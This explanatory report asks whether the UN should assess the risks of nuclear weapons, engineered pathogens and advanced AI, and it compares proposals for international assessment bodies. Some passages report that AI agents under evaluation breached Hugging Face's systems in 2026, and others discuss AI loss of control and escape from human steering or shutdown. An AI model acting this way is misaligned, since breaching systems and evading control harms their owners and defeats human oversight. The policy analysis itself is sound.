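# Should the United Nations assess the risks of destructive technologies?

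## What is a destructive technology, and what would the UN be asked to do?

A destructive technology is one whose use, misuse or failure could cause mass death or disable whole societies. The phrase is a working label with no standing in treaty law. Nuclear weapons are the oldest clear case, and engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are newer candidates. Governments and companies keep much of what they know about these technologies secret, so outsiders often have to guess how dangerous they are. One proposed remedy is for a body of the United Nations (UN), to which nearly every state belongs, to assess the risks, coordinate with governments' own assessments, and explain the results in public reports.

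### Three cases and a disputed label

In 1954 US scientists tested a new design of thermonuclear bomb in a secret experiment, Castle Bravo. They had calculated a yield of 6 megatons, give or take 2, because they assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the device would feed the reaction. Both isotopes did, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The philosopher Nick Bostrom recounts this failure of risk assessment in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

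The worst case for engineered pathogens is a germ that could kill billions of people after a single release. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people making one in a year, which would endanger civilisation, whereas a crude nuclear device made by the same group would endanger a city. Nobody has built such a germ, but al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to get biological weapons.

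The AI case rests on a real event, but one that fell far short of mass death. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's expert panel on AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, examined the breach. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), uses "loss of control" for situations where people can no longer count on being able to steer an AI system that acts by itself, keep it within limits or shut it down. The panel is concerned that the same mechanisms could do far more harm in more capable agents, though it does not predict that they will.

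Many people reasonably dislike the label "destructive technology", because most of these technologies also have peaceful uses. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) explains that the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons forbid certain purposes rather than whole branches of science, and that both promote peaceful applications. AI is even harder to define, since it is a family of techniques rather than a single product. Rhodes and Kemp think that certain AI systems and end uses, such as cyberwarfare, form a cluster that governments could govern. The AI panel's first report called AI "neither inherently good nor bad", according to *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* (Moon, 2026). A government that wants reactors, vaccines or better schools may fairly take the label as an accusation. The label makes most sense when it refers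 to a particular capability held by a particular actor.

Authors also disagree about how large a disaster has to be. Rhodes and Kemp call a risk globally catastrophic if it could plausibly kill a tenth of the world's people, or about 800 million today. Bostrom defines "civilizational devastation" as the death of at least 15 per cent of the population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The loss of a single large city would meet neither threshold, but any government would want warning of it, so the looser standard of mass death is more practical for an assessor.

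### Assessing, coordinating, explaining

A risk assessment is a reasoned statement of what could go wrong, how likely it is, how bad it would be and how sure the assessors are. The last part needs care because experts can be too confident. The Castle Bravo scientists gave a range for the bomb's yield, and the true yield was almost twice the top of that range.

Separately, the UN could be asked to coordinate the national risk assessments that many governments already have. These rank the dangers a country faces and often come in a secret and a public version. A UN body could compare the rankings, ask why they differ, and encourage governments to use common terms, but it would have no authority to correct them.

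Explaining the results in public would take more than removing official secrets, because some true information is dangerous whoever publishes it. This is known as an information hazard. After the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he wanted colleagues to stop publishing on the subject, but few would listen unless he gave a reason, and giving it would spread the idea. A public report on engineered pathogens would pose much the same problem. The tasks are also in tension, because the more an assessment relies on secret evidence, the less of its reasoning can be made public.

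Assessing risks is different from regulation, inspection and emergency response. Regulators set rules, inspectors check whether people keep them, and emergency services act once something has gone wrong. The chemical and biological weapons treaties both set rules, but only the chemical one has inspectors. At the time of Rhodes and Kemp's survey, first published in 2019, the chemical treaty's organisation had around 500 staff and about €70 million a year. The biological treaty had a support unit of three people and no verification system, after negotiations for one failed in the early 2000s. Responsibility for asteroids is also divided. Scientists who work with UN committees find and track them well and plan how to deflect them, while preparation for an actual impact falls mostly to general disaster agencies.

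The proposed assessor would resemble the astronomers more than the inspectors. This would make it cheaper and less threatening to governments, but it could not enter a laboratory to check its owners' claims.

### How the UN can act

The UN's powers come from the United Nations Charter, its founding treaty of 1945, and from decisions that member states make under it, so it has no power of its own to study whatever seems dangerous.

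Every member state has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly may discuss any matter within the scope of the Charter, start studies, make recommendations and create subsidiary bodies, and it approves the budget. It could therefore set up and fund an assessor, but it could not make a state hand over evidence, because it can only make recommendations to governments on such matters. Recommendations on international peace and security need two thirds of the members present and voting, while most other questions need a simple majority, so a proposal may pass more easily if its sponsors present it as science rather than security.

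The fifteen-member Security Council makes the UN's binding decisions, which all UN members agree in the Charter to carry out. It may investigate any situation that might lead to international friction. But a decision on anything beyond procedure takes nine votes, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members", so China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States each have a veto. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council is seeking a peaceful settlement, which narrows the veto a little. All five permanent members have nuclear weapons, so a binding inquiry into nuclear risk would need at least the acquiescence of the governments with the most nuclear secrets to protect.

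The Secretary-General heads the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, who may not take instructions from any government. Article 99 lets the Secretary-General bring to the Council any matter that he or she believes threatens international peace, so an alarming finding about a technology could reach the Council without a vote. However, the office's independence is limited because the Assembly appoints the Secretary-General only on the Council's recommendation. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reported on 4 December that the Council still could not agree on a successor to António Guterres, who is due to leave at the end of December 2026.

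The UN Charter does not establish a permanent scientific body, so member states create a panel when they want expert advice. The General Assembly created the AI panel, which has 40 experts, by a resolution in August 2025. The best-known model for such panels is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its scientists assess climate research, and its member governments approve the summaries of their reports.

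In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who once represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes that all such arrangements must meet two conflicting needs. Governments need assessments that fit political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be believed. He adds that institutions lose their authority when they fail to balance the two.

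Each of these routes depends on a mandate, the written decision that sets out what a UN body may and may not do. The Secretary-General's power to warn the Council is already in the Charter, but a new programme of assessment would need a decision by member states. States often issue mandates but don't always provide new money for them. The United Nations' *UN80 Initiative* (2025), the Secretary-General's review of the system, counts more than 40,000 resolutions, decisions and presidential statements that have issued mandates since 1946. In 2024 more than 15 per cent of Assembly resolutions ordered new activities "within existing resources", meaning without additional money, a phrase over four times as common as in 2000. An assessor created on those terms might have too little money to do most of its work.

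### Why an international assessor?

Bostrom gives the most general reason for assessing such risks. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The main premise of his argument, the vulnerable world hypothesis, is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing harm, there is no dependable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake, and human motives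 vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly as a result.

He regards the premise as an open question and thinks only that it would be unreasonable to be confident it is false. His remedies, much stronger policing and global governance, go far beyond a body that writes reports, which would leave the semi-anarchic condition almost unchanged. But the proposal for such a body does not depend on his premise, because grey balls such as the hydrogen bomb are reason enough to want a competent outside opinion.

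How much such an opinion would help depends on where the danger comes from. If well-meaning, fully coordinated scientists would go ahead with a physics experiment because they had misjudged a hidden risk, better assessment is what they need. It would do much less for rivals in an arms race. Bostrom imagines that the leaders of the Manhattan Project, the wartime US programme to build the atomic bomb, had found a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study would settle the matter. Even with an accurate estimate of the risk, they might still have tested the bomb for fear that Germany would build one.

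The real history supports the case for an outside assessor. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory, ordered calculations. These indicated that it would not happen, and the first test in 1945 confirmed this. The people building the bomb had assessed a risk to everyone on Earth in secret, so although they got it right, nobody outside the project could have told them if they had been wrong.

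Advocates of an international assessor usually start by pointing out that the harm crosses borders, as the fallout from Castle Bravo did. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) describes such risks as typically transnational and as a collective action problem, because a country that reduces them shares the benefit with everyone else, so each is tempted to do too little. Advocates also argue that many states lack the expertise to assess the risks themselves. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and the others have no weapons designers of their own to consult. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the UN's panel on AI argued that governments are making large decisions based on conflicting evidence that does not always reflect local realities. The panel has an interest in being needed, but it is hard to see how a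 small foreign ministry could test a leading AI model by itself.

Even governments with their own experts have reasons to distort what those experts find. A state racing a rival to develop a technology wants its own programme to look safe and the rival's to look reckless. Officials may also avoid awkward questions. Bostrom notes that war planners during the Cold War largely ignored the possibility of nuclear winter, the severe cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. An outside body would have blind spots too, but they would differ from those of a government.

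The first doubt about a UN assessment is whether states would share the evidence it needs. The states that know most about a destructive technology are generally the ones that have built it, and they have the least reason to share. They would reveal weaknesses to rivals and learn little in return, because states with no programme would have almost nothing to contribute, though they would gain a great deal. Even an honest warning can lead a government to build the technology. When Szilard and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt to the danger of atomic weapons, the US government eventually responded by building them as fast as it could. Rivals do have some reason to talk, since neither side wants the other to have an accident, but they can do so by sharing selected findings and withholding the rest.

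### Has the UN been looking?

In *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) tried to measure how much attention the UN pays to such dangers. They examined documents in the UN Digital Library for mentions of existential risks, which they defined as threats to human civilisation or to the survival of humanity. Nuclear war accounted for 67 of the 97 mentions (69 per cent), and the other 30 included mentions of existential risk as a general category. They concluded that the UN was paying too little attention to existential risks, and urged member states to press for action on AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanic eruptions.

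The figure is striking but weak evidence, because 97 mentions is a tiny number for so large a library and any count depends on what qualifies as a mention. Diplomats can spend a week on pandemic preparedness without describing disease as a threat to human survival. The share of mentions also doesn't show whether the attention to nuclear war was adequate. Boyd and Wilson were aware that talk and action can differ. In *Existential Risk*, a short commentary on their paper, Gordon quotes their advice that analysis should "move beyond the statistics of rhetoric" and look at what people are actually doing.

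The UN has since paid more attention to some of these risks, especially AI. In September 2021 the Secretary-General issued *Our Common Agenda*, which called for joint action on global risks including pandemics, according to a post on the New Zealand public health site PHCC. The International Science Council's *Hazards with escalation potential* (2023), a briefing note prepared with the UN's disaster risk office, covered nuclear winter, deadly pandemics and AI together, though it still listed AI among the "missing and underrepresented" drivers of global risk. The AI panel followed in 2025. By the Assembly's High-Level Week in September 2026, when world leaders meet in New York, AI was a prominent subject in both the Assembly and the Security Council, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Someone would have to repeat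 the 2020 count to find out whether engineered pathogens or supervolcanoes have gained as much attention.

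## What new UN or international bodies have been proposed?

Since 2017, researchers and campaigners have published at least five designs for an international body that would assess the dangers of technology. Two are for offices within the UN's staff, one is for an expert panel on every kind of global catastrophe, and two deal only with AI. Their designers disagree about who should write the assessments and how much say governments should have. They differ little on access to evidence, since none would let the new body demand a secret document or test a company's AI model without the company's consent.

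### Two offices for threats to human survival

In the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk*, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues made the oldest of the five proposals, a UN Office of Existential Risk Reduction. They count only extinction or permanent ruin as existential, so the office would not cover a war that killed a hundred million people but left the rest able to rebuild. Many UN agencies already touch on existential risks, and the office would try to make sure that none was overlooked. It would support research, connect researchers with the parts of the UN that deal with states engaged in risky activities, and alert the whole UN system if a new threat appeared without warning.

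Farquhar and colleagues gave the idea only three paragraphs and did not say who would appoint the staff. They considered starting a small team inside the UN's disaster risk office or its humanitarian office and splitting it off once it could stand alone, although both offices tend to focus on frequent disasters. They also considered having the Secretary-General set up a high-level panel. Nothing in the proposal would give the office access to governments' secrets. This is a serious gap, since they warned in the same report that a commissioner for future generations without security clearance might be unable to engage with everything a government does.

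They acknowledged other drawbacks. A weak office could do harm by leading other agencies to assume that the problem was being handled. The office would probably get into disputes over jurisdiction, and it would have to promise not to take money from existing bodies. It might also need a member state to champion it. In 2021 the UN still had no such office, and another group began campaigning for one.

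The campaign for a UN Office on Strategic Threats began with an open letter to António Guterres, which appears in *200 leaders call for new UN Office to coordinate global research* (2021) by The Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future. More than 200 people signed the letter, including the internet pioneer Vint Cerf and the Nobel laureate Oscar Arias. They asked Guterres to support a General Assembly resolution that would order a feasibility study of the office. The office would identify and monitor long-term threats to human survival and coordinate research on them. The study would have covered appointments, budgets and access to evidence.

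Jerome Glenn, who heads the think tank, argued that the UN needs people who work only on long-term concerns, because immediate crises always seem to push them aside. That is a good reason for a separate office, but the campaign's list of threats shows how hard the office's work would be. In a press release that September, the Millennium Project named ten threats, only about half of which are technologies. It listed loss of control over AI and a lone attacker with a synthetic pathogen alongside malicious nanotechnology, a particle accelerator accident and the weakening of the Earth's magnetic field, without indicating which is more likely.

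The organisers delivered the letter on 2 September 2021. According to The Millennium Project's *Updates on the Open Letter to the UN Secretary-General* (2022), Guterres responded by asking Glenn to meet the head of the strategic planning unit in his office and the staff who would carry out *Our Common Agenda*, his plan for UN reform. In the plan, Guterres promised periodic reports on foresight and global risk, and Glenn told the signatories that the "thrust" of their proposal was now in it. This was a generous reading, because the signatories had asked for a study of a permanent office and got a meeting and an invitation to help with reports. The letter probably had little influence on the plan, which Guterres published the same month he received it.

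The UN released the first of the periodic reports in July 2025, according to IISD's *Inaugural report identifies AI frontier tech as top risks in 2025 2031*, and the second in September 2026. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) describes the second as a survey of 1,300 people in government, business, civil society and the UN, who rated 28 risks for likelihood, severity, timing and the readiness of international institutions. For readiness, they ranked AI and frontier technologies 24th, cybersecurity breakdown 26th and geoengineering disasters 27th.

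These results are useful, but they come from a poll of informed opinion, which is no substitute for assessing the risks themselves. According to the United Nations' own summary, the perceived importance of biorisks and new pandemics fell more than that of any other risk because attention has shifted in the six years since Covid-19. That shift in attention does not make engineered pathogens less dangerous.

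### A catastrophe panel modelled on the IPCC

Bressler and Alstott (2023) made a far more detailed proposal in *The International Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks (IPGCR)*. Their panel would cover only risks that could cause human extinction or the worldwide collapse of civilisation, whatever their source, and would pay special attention to how these risks interact.

The General Assembly would create the panel by resolution. Each participating country would send one delegate to an assembly, which would elect an executive board and a five-member board for each broad field of work. Each five-member board would have at least two members from developed economies and at least two from developing ones. These boards would appoint two leaders for each report, who would recruit volunteer experts to write it. Governments would therefore choose most of the scientists only indirectly.

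The experts would review existing research rather than do their own, giving priority to peer-reviewed work. They could use reports from governments and industry, but could not compel anyone to provide them. Their knowledge of secret weapons programmes would be limited to what governments had chosen to publish.

Delegates would vote on whether to start each report. Once it was ready, they would endorse the findings as a whole and the summary for policymakers line by line, with 90 per cent approval needed each time. If all 193 UN members took part, it would take 20 of them to block a sentence, which is a real advantage over a unanimity rule, under which one country could do so. Bressler and Alstott partly undermine this advantage by also asking for policy recommendations, since a government that would accept a grim estimate may well oppose a recommendation about what it should do.

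The experts would not have to agree, however. The reports would describe where experts agree and disagree and how uncertain they are, and would include unlikely outcomes that a consensus text might leave out. Even a report on an urgent subject would take well over a year, because drafting would take about a year and expert and government reviews would follow.

The panel remains a proposal. Meanwhile, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge led a much looser network of experts. Its report *Building a Science-Policy Interface* summarises work on catastrophic risk by people from more than 30 organisations between 2021 and 2023. According to CSER's *A Science Policy Interface for GCR*, members of the resulting expert group worked with the UN's disaster risk office and the Secretary-General's office, among others. A network like this is cheap and needs no vote in the Assembly,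 but governments don't have to answer its questions or read its reports.

### Two designs for AI alone

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible institutions. Only the Commission on Frontier AI would have assessment as its main job. It would bring experts together to establish where they agree on the opportunities and risks of the most advanced AI. A separate organisation would set standards and possibly check compliance.

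Ho and colleagues wanted broad geographic representation in the commission's main decision-making bodies, mostly scientists in its working groups, and clear separation of the experts from officials pursuing national interests. They left open whether it should be a new institution or part of an existing one. If it copied the IPCC, member states would nominate the experts.

The commission's main difficulty with evidence would be having so little to review. For comparison, Ho and colleagues cite a recent IPCC assessment in which 234 scientists drew on 14,000 papers. The commission might have to stimulate research by holding conferences and publishing research agendas before it had enough to assess. Ho and colleagues consider its aim worthwhile in most circumstances, but doubt that a broadly representative commission could reach a scientific consensus when the science is limited and the politics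 are difficult. They suggest that less formal scientific panels might keep up better.

By 2024 UN members were already negotiating over a panel on AI. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues drew on an expert workshop to argue in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) that no single institution could do everything people wanted. Their ideal was a rigorous assessment, at least once a year, that covers every important issue, uses current data and wins the support of governments everywhere.

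These aims conflict. A narrow report on advanced AI would frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on its benefits, while a broad one would take longer and give governments more to disagree about. Peer-reviewed papers are the safest evidence, but much of the latest data belongs to companies. Independent scientists can work fast, but governments are more likely to accept a text they helped write.

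Their solution was to divide the work. In the UN process, governments and scientists would write reports together over several years, covering AI's benefits and a wide range of risks. Separately, independent academics would publish a report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year. The academics would have editorial control, and governments might only endorse the list of questions. This annual report would build on the International AI Safety Report, the scientific review begun after the 2023 Bletchley summit. The UN could formally request the annual report as a contribution to its own work, but the two processes would publish on separate schedules.

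Pouget and colleagues did not want to put the annual report under the UN, because it lacked staff as knowledgeable as those at the UK's AI security institute, but they also had reservations about every other host. The network of national AI institutes was still young and included only a small group of friendly countries. The OECD, whose 38 members are mostly rich states, had the best record of producing technical reports but was unlikely to include China as an equal partner. The International Science Council was more independent and inclusive but often depended on funding for individual projects. They conceded that if only one process were possible, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most workable.

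They also considered how to get evidence from companies more carefully than the others did. A trusted intermediary could collect test results and data on how people use AI models, remove or combine the sensitive details, and pass the rest to scientists. Reporting requirements and legal protection might encourage companies to provide accurate information. But unless a law compelled them to share it, companies could still withhold the most worrying results.

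Some of these proposals involve the same people. Haydn Belfield co-wrote both the 2017 report and the Carnegie paper, and Robert Trager co-wrote the Carnegie paper and the one by Ho and colleagues. Yoshua Bengio, another of Ho's co-authors, led the Bletchley review and now co-chairs the UN's AI panel. The proposals' broad agreement that the world needs an expert assessment is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five separate groups would be.

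### One body for every hazard, or one for each technology?

A single body could compare the risks of different technologies. A government with money for one new programme needs to know whether to spend it on AI or engineered pathogens. Separate panels would struggle to answer that, because each would have its own definitions and timescales and a reason to present its own subject as the most urgent.

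Some dangers also involve more than one field. At a Security Council meeting in September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, named misuse as one of two major risks from AI and gave the development of biological weapons as an example, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). AI researchers can test what a model will explain to a novice, but they need biologists to judge whether the novice could use the explanation to make a weapon.

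Specialists are needed to work out which of these interactions matter and why, because asking people which risks are connected isn't enough. *聯合國報告：「大規模戰爭」飆升16名成全球最迫切政治風險* (吳, 2026) reported that the UN's 2026 survey identified 705 links between risks, the strongest between geopolitical tension and war. But 28 risks allow only 756 one-way links between pairs. If the survey counted links this way, respondents connected almost every risk to almost every other.

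The need for specialists is also the main argument for separate bodies. Pouget and colleagues thought AI alone was too much for one process, and an all-hazards panel would also need expertise in weapons physics and virology. Its mandate would probably be harder to negotiate too, because nuclear-armed states that accept a panel on AI might resist one that could assess their arsenals.

Bressler and Alstott offer a partial answer. Their panel would have a separate team for each risk, and every team would use the same broad headings, including severity, timing and likelihood, so the panel could study each risk in depth and still compare them. *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century* proposes a permanent technical body on catastrophic risks that would use methods from the insurance industry and publish independent reports for the UN. Common methods would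 help with comparison, but insurers' methods work best with a long record of past losses, and none exists for engineered pandemics or loss of control over AI. Neither proposal would make the mandate easier to negotiate.

Governments have so far been more willing to act on a single technology than on all hazards together. The all-hazards campaigns led at most to a periodic survey, whereas the UN now has a working panel on AI. Public concern about AI probably explains much of the difference, so the difference is weak evidence about which design would produce better assessments. The Millennium Project has itself since focused on a single technology. In *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI*, it calls for a UN convention and agency on artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). The agency would enforce rules as well as study risks.

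Separate panels seem better, provided that a small shared staff keeps their definitions consistent and organises joint studies where their subjects overlap. That staff would do much of the coordination that Farquhar and colleagues had in mind in 2017, without needing expertise in every subject.

### Should governments or scientists be in charge?

The best argument for government control is that officials take more notice of a text they have negotiated. Pouget and colleagues think the negotiation is valuable in itself, because the people involved also work on domestic policy and in other international talks. A government will also find it awkward to reject a finding that its own delegate accepted.

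A body modeled on the IPCC would be slow and perhaps less frank. The IPCC usually takes five to seven years to complete an assessment, and a report on AI begun five years ago would have started before ChatGPT existed. Critics have also accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise.

Scientists working independently can publish sooner and judge for themselves whether research that has not been peer reviewed is good enough to use. They can also make forecasts and describe possible futures, which easily become political when governments write them. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) takes this approach furthest by proposing that one of the field's main research conferences take the leading role.

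But somebody has to choose the scientists and set their rules. The UK government did this alone for the Bletchley review and gave the chair full editorial control. Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich, and Ireland's representative objected that the interim report's tone was "excessively negative". AI experts may also have commercial interests, since many work for the companies that build the systems. Ho's co-authors included employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

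Ho and colleagues argue that climate scientists belong to an established discipline, which helps protect the IPCC from political pressure even though governments nominate its experts. Research on advanced AI risks lacks such a discipline, so governments could choose sympathetic experts more easily. But a consensus among independent scientists would also deserve less deference than one in climate science.

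UNSCEAR, a UN committee on radiation, offers a compromise. Governments supply it with data and review its drafts, but do not approve the final reports. Pouget and colleagues thought this would work less well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable, and UNSCEAR has only 31 member countries and avoids the subject of nuclear technology's economic benefits.

The UN nevertheless left the writing to scientists. The Assembly created the AI panel after what The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls arduous negotiations, led by Costa Rica and Spain. Xinhua reported that the panel's preliminary report covered seven domains, from the economy to child safety. The panel thus combines the breadth that Pouget and colleagues wanted for the UN process with the scientific authorship they wanted for the separate report. They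 had warned that a scientist-led UN process might dilute the treatment of AI risks and still miss the political benefits of involving governments. So far the panel has not diluted its treatment of risks, since it devoted its first thematic brief to the Hugging Face breach.

For a technology that changes as fast as AI, the scientists have the better case, as long as governments can help set the questions and comment on drafts. Joint writing may be worth the delay for nuclear weapons, where the science changes more slowly and governments hold most of the information.

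### Recent calls for evidence, and the proposals compared

By late 2026 prominent figures were asking for more than any of the five proposals would provide. At the Security Council meeting in September, Bengio called for a shared system for reporting AI incidents, OpenAI's Sam Altman for common standards for measuring what AI models can do, and Amodei for ways to let states assess the most advanced models. On 23 November Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight and credible ways to evaluate powerful systems, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). An assessor with access to test results and incident reports would need to rely much less on what companies choose to publish. The table compares the five earlier proposals.

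| Proposal | Who would choose the experts? | Risks covered | Evidence | Role of governments | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Office of Existential Risk Reduction, in *Existential Risk* | Not specified | Threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential | Existing and new research, with no power to demand secrets | One might champion the office | The UN still had no such office in 2021 |
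| UN Office on Strategic Threats, sought by The Millennium Project | A matter for the feasibility study | Long-term threats to human survival, natural and man-made | A matter for the feasibility study | The Assembly would order the study | A meeting with UN planners, and periodic UN risk reports that Guterres had planned separately |
| International Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks, by Bressler and Alstott | Report leaders, under boards elected by national delegates | Collapse of civilisation or human extinction from any cause | Existing research and reports | Delegates endorse reports by 90 per cent votes | Still a proposal |
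| Commission on Frontier AI, by Ho and colleagues | Member states, if it followed the IPCC | Opportunities and risks of advanced AI | Existing research, plus efforts to encourage more | Seats on the main decision-making bodies, with a buffer protecting the experts | The UN's AI panel does similar work |
| UN process and separate annual report, by Pouget and colleagues | Not settled for either | AI's benefits and wide-ranging risks in the UN process, advanced AI risks in the annual report | Research, plus company data through intermediaries | Joint authors of the UN reports, with little say over the annual one | The UN created a broad panel whose scientists write the reports |

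## Which of these risks do UN bodies already assess, and what do they leave out?

UN offices already write about nuclear, biological and AI risks, so a new assessor could build on their work. Most of it consists of the Secretary-General's reports on science and weapons, advice from a board of disarmament specialists, a worldwide survey about global risks, and several efforts on biology. Together, these describe most of the dangers and rank some, but none estimates how likely a catastrophe is. Engineered pathogens also still have no scientific panel of their own.

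### The Secretary-General's reports on new technology

Science and technology have been on the agenda of the General Assembly's disarmament committee since 1988. According to UNODA, the UN's Office for Disarmament Affairs, the Assembly agreed in 1990 that countries should become better able to follow technological change. In 2017 it asked the Secretary-General to report on current developments. The reports appear under his name, but UNODA seems to draft them, since its *Report of the Secretary-General on current developments in science and technology* credits the office with an enhanced version of the 2020 edition.

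The United Nations' *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (2025) covers seven groups of technology in 17 pages: AI and autonomy, uncrewed systems such as drones, digital technologies, biology and chemistry, space and aerospace, electromagnetic technologies, and materials. Each part summarises recent developments and lists the treaties and committees that deal with them. All the evidence it cites is public. Nearly a third of the 36 footnotes refer to work by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, and others to scientific journals, think tanks, OpenAI and a *New Yorker* article.

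This is a useful catalogue for a diplomat who needs to know what a hypersonic glide vehicle is, but it does not rank the technologies or estimate how likely any of them is to cause a disaster. In the passage on AI and biology, Guterres reports that AI may lower the expertise needed to develop a biological weapon, and that companies and national AI institutes have begun to test for this. He cites early studies by OpenAI and the research organisation RAND but does not give their results.

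The wording is also diplomatic. One paragraph mentions allegations that "a State" has tested an object in orbit, possibly in connection with stationing nuclear weapons there, but it does not name the state or assess whether the allegations are credible. The Secretary-General works for all the member states and so has reason to be cautious, but the paragraph would be of little help to a government trying to judge the danger.

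Nuclear weapons have no section of their own and come up only in connection with newer technologies, such as missiles that could carry them and 3D printers that can make parts for enriching uranium. That is reasonable for a report requested on current developments, but it leaves existing arsenals outside the series. The section on AI is almost entirely about military uses and does not discuss loss of control. It came out a year before AI agents breached Hugging Face.

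The United Nations' *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (2024) has the same stated purpose as the 2025 edition. In the Pact for the Future, an agreement of September 2024, world leaders asked the Secretary-General to continue these updates. They will probably remain catalogues unless the Assembly asks for something else. Guterres pointed out that governments discuss individual technologies in many forums but pay less attention to what happens when technologies combine, and he recommended that they choose a forum for discussing this. Any new assessor would have to fill that gap.

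### A board looks ahead to 2045

The Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters consists of 15 outside specialists and the director of UNIDIR. Guterres asked it to carry out a foresight exercise in 2024 and 2025, looking as far ahead as 2045, the UN's hundredth anniversary. Foresight here means working through possible futures systematically so that institutions can prepare for them, without trying to predict which one will happen.

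The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2025) describes how the board's members mapped eight fields of technology, including AI, quantum technologies and biotechnology. They then identified opportunities, risks and broader trends, compared these with what UN forums already discuss, and made recommendations. They heard from the bodies responsible for the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties, and from academics including an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Most members were diplomats or scholars of law and international relations, so they were better placed to find gaps in diplomacy than to judge technical claims.

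They feared that building AI into the command of nuclear weapons could leave leaders less time to decide and so lead to escalation by mistake. They also worried that artificial general intelligence could surpass human intelligence, act autonomously and, if poorly controlled, might cause large-scale harm, for example by disrupting critical infrastructure. They saw a role for the UN in bringing scientists and companies together to explore safeguards, including "kill switches".

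Mirror organisms would be living things built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. Nobody has made one, but 38 scientists warned in *Science* in December 2024 that mirror bacteria could threaten all life on the planet. The Board wrote that developments in this field could bring "unprecedented, perhaps existential, risks". The Secretary-General's science report, dated one day earlier, called mirror life largely theoretical but noted that the underlying research was advancing.

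Both statements can be true, because the Board described how bad the outcome could be, and the science report described how close anyone was to causing it. A proper risk assessment would cover both, along with how many years of work remain, which steps are hardest, and how sure the experts are, but neither document does this.

Several of the Board's 17 recommendations concern compliance with international law or help for developing countries, but others would make a future assessment easier. The Board wanted member states to agree on how to categorise the risks of new technologies, which they would need to do before comparing national assessments. It asked the Secretary-General to arrange regular meetings between the chairs of the scientific advisory bodies for different disarmament agreements. It also wanted UNIDIR to build a database of good practices and suggested a summit on military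 uses of new technology before 2030.

The Board also considered a permanent UN body to monitor scientific developments that affect peace and security, which is close to the proposal this report examines. It decided that the idea needed more discussion before it could make a definite recommendation. The Board's members came from the United States, Russia, China and India, among other countries, so the extent of their agreement is encouraging. That mix of countries may also explain why the Board put off this idea, the most ambitious one it considered.

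The same report also covers the finances of UNIDIR, which the Board oversees. In 2024 the institute raised a record $13.9 million from 46 donors, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The UN's regular budget paid for only two of the institute's 78 posts. The United States suspended its funding in early 2025 and then restored part of it, leaving a loss of $1.3 million. UNIDIR abolished three posts and had less capacity for work on biological weapons, although new agreements with the European Union and the United Kingdom later made up for the lost money. An assessor that relied on donors in the same way could lose its expertise on a subject if one government cut its funding.

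### What 1,111 people thought in 2024

The UN Global Risk Report covers far more than weapons. Guterres's strategic planning staff wrote the first edition, published in July 2025. They reviewed more than 40 existing risk reports, listed over 100 risks and cut the list to 28. They ran an online survey between February and May 2024 and, after removing incomplete and duplicate answers, had 1,111 responses from 136 countries.

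The largest group, 436 people, were academics and risk experts, including specialists in banking and political risk. Another 387 worked for civil society organisations, 106 for private companies and 86 for the UN. Only 83 of the 193 member states sent an official response. Europe and North America accounted for 46 per cent of respondents but have only about one in seven of the world's people.

Respondents gave each risk two ratings from 1 to 7, one for how likely it was to harm a large portion of humanity by 2050 and one for how severe the effects would be. UN staff combined the two ratings into an importance score. The published scores run from 23.4 to 37.2, which is consistent with multiplying the two ratings, for a maximum possible score of 49.

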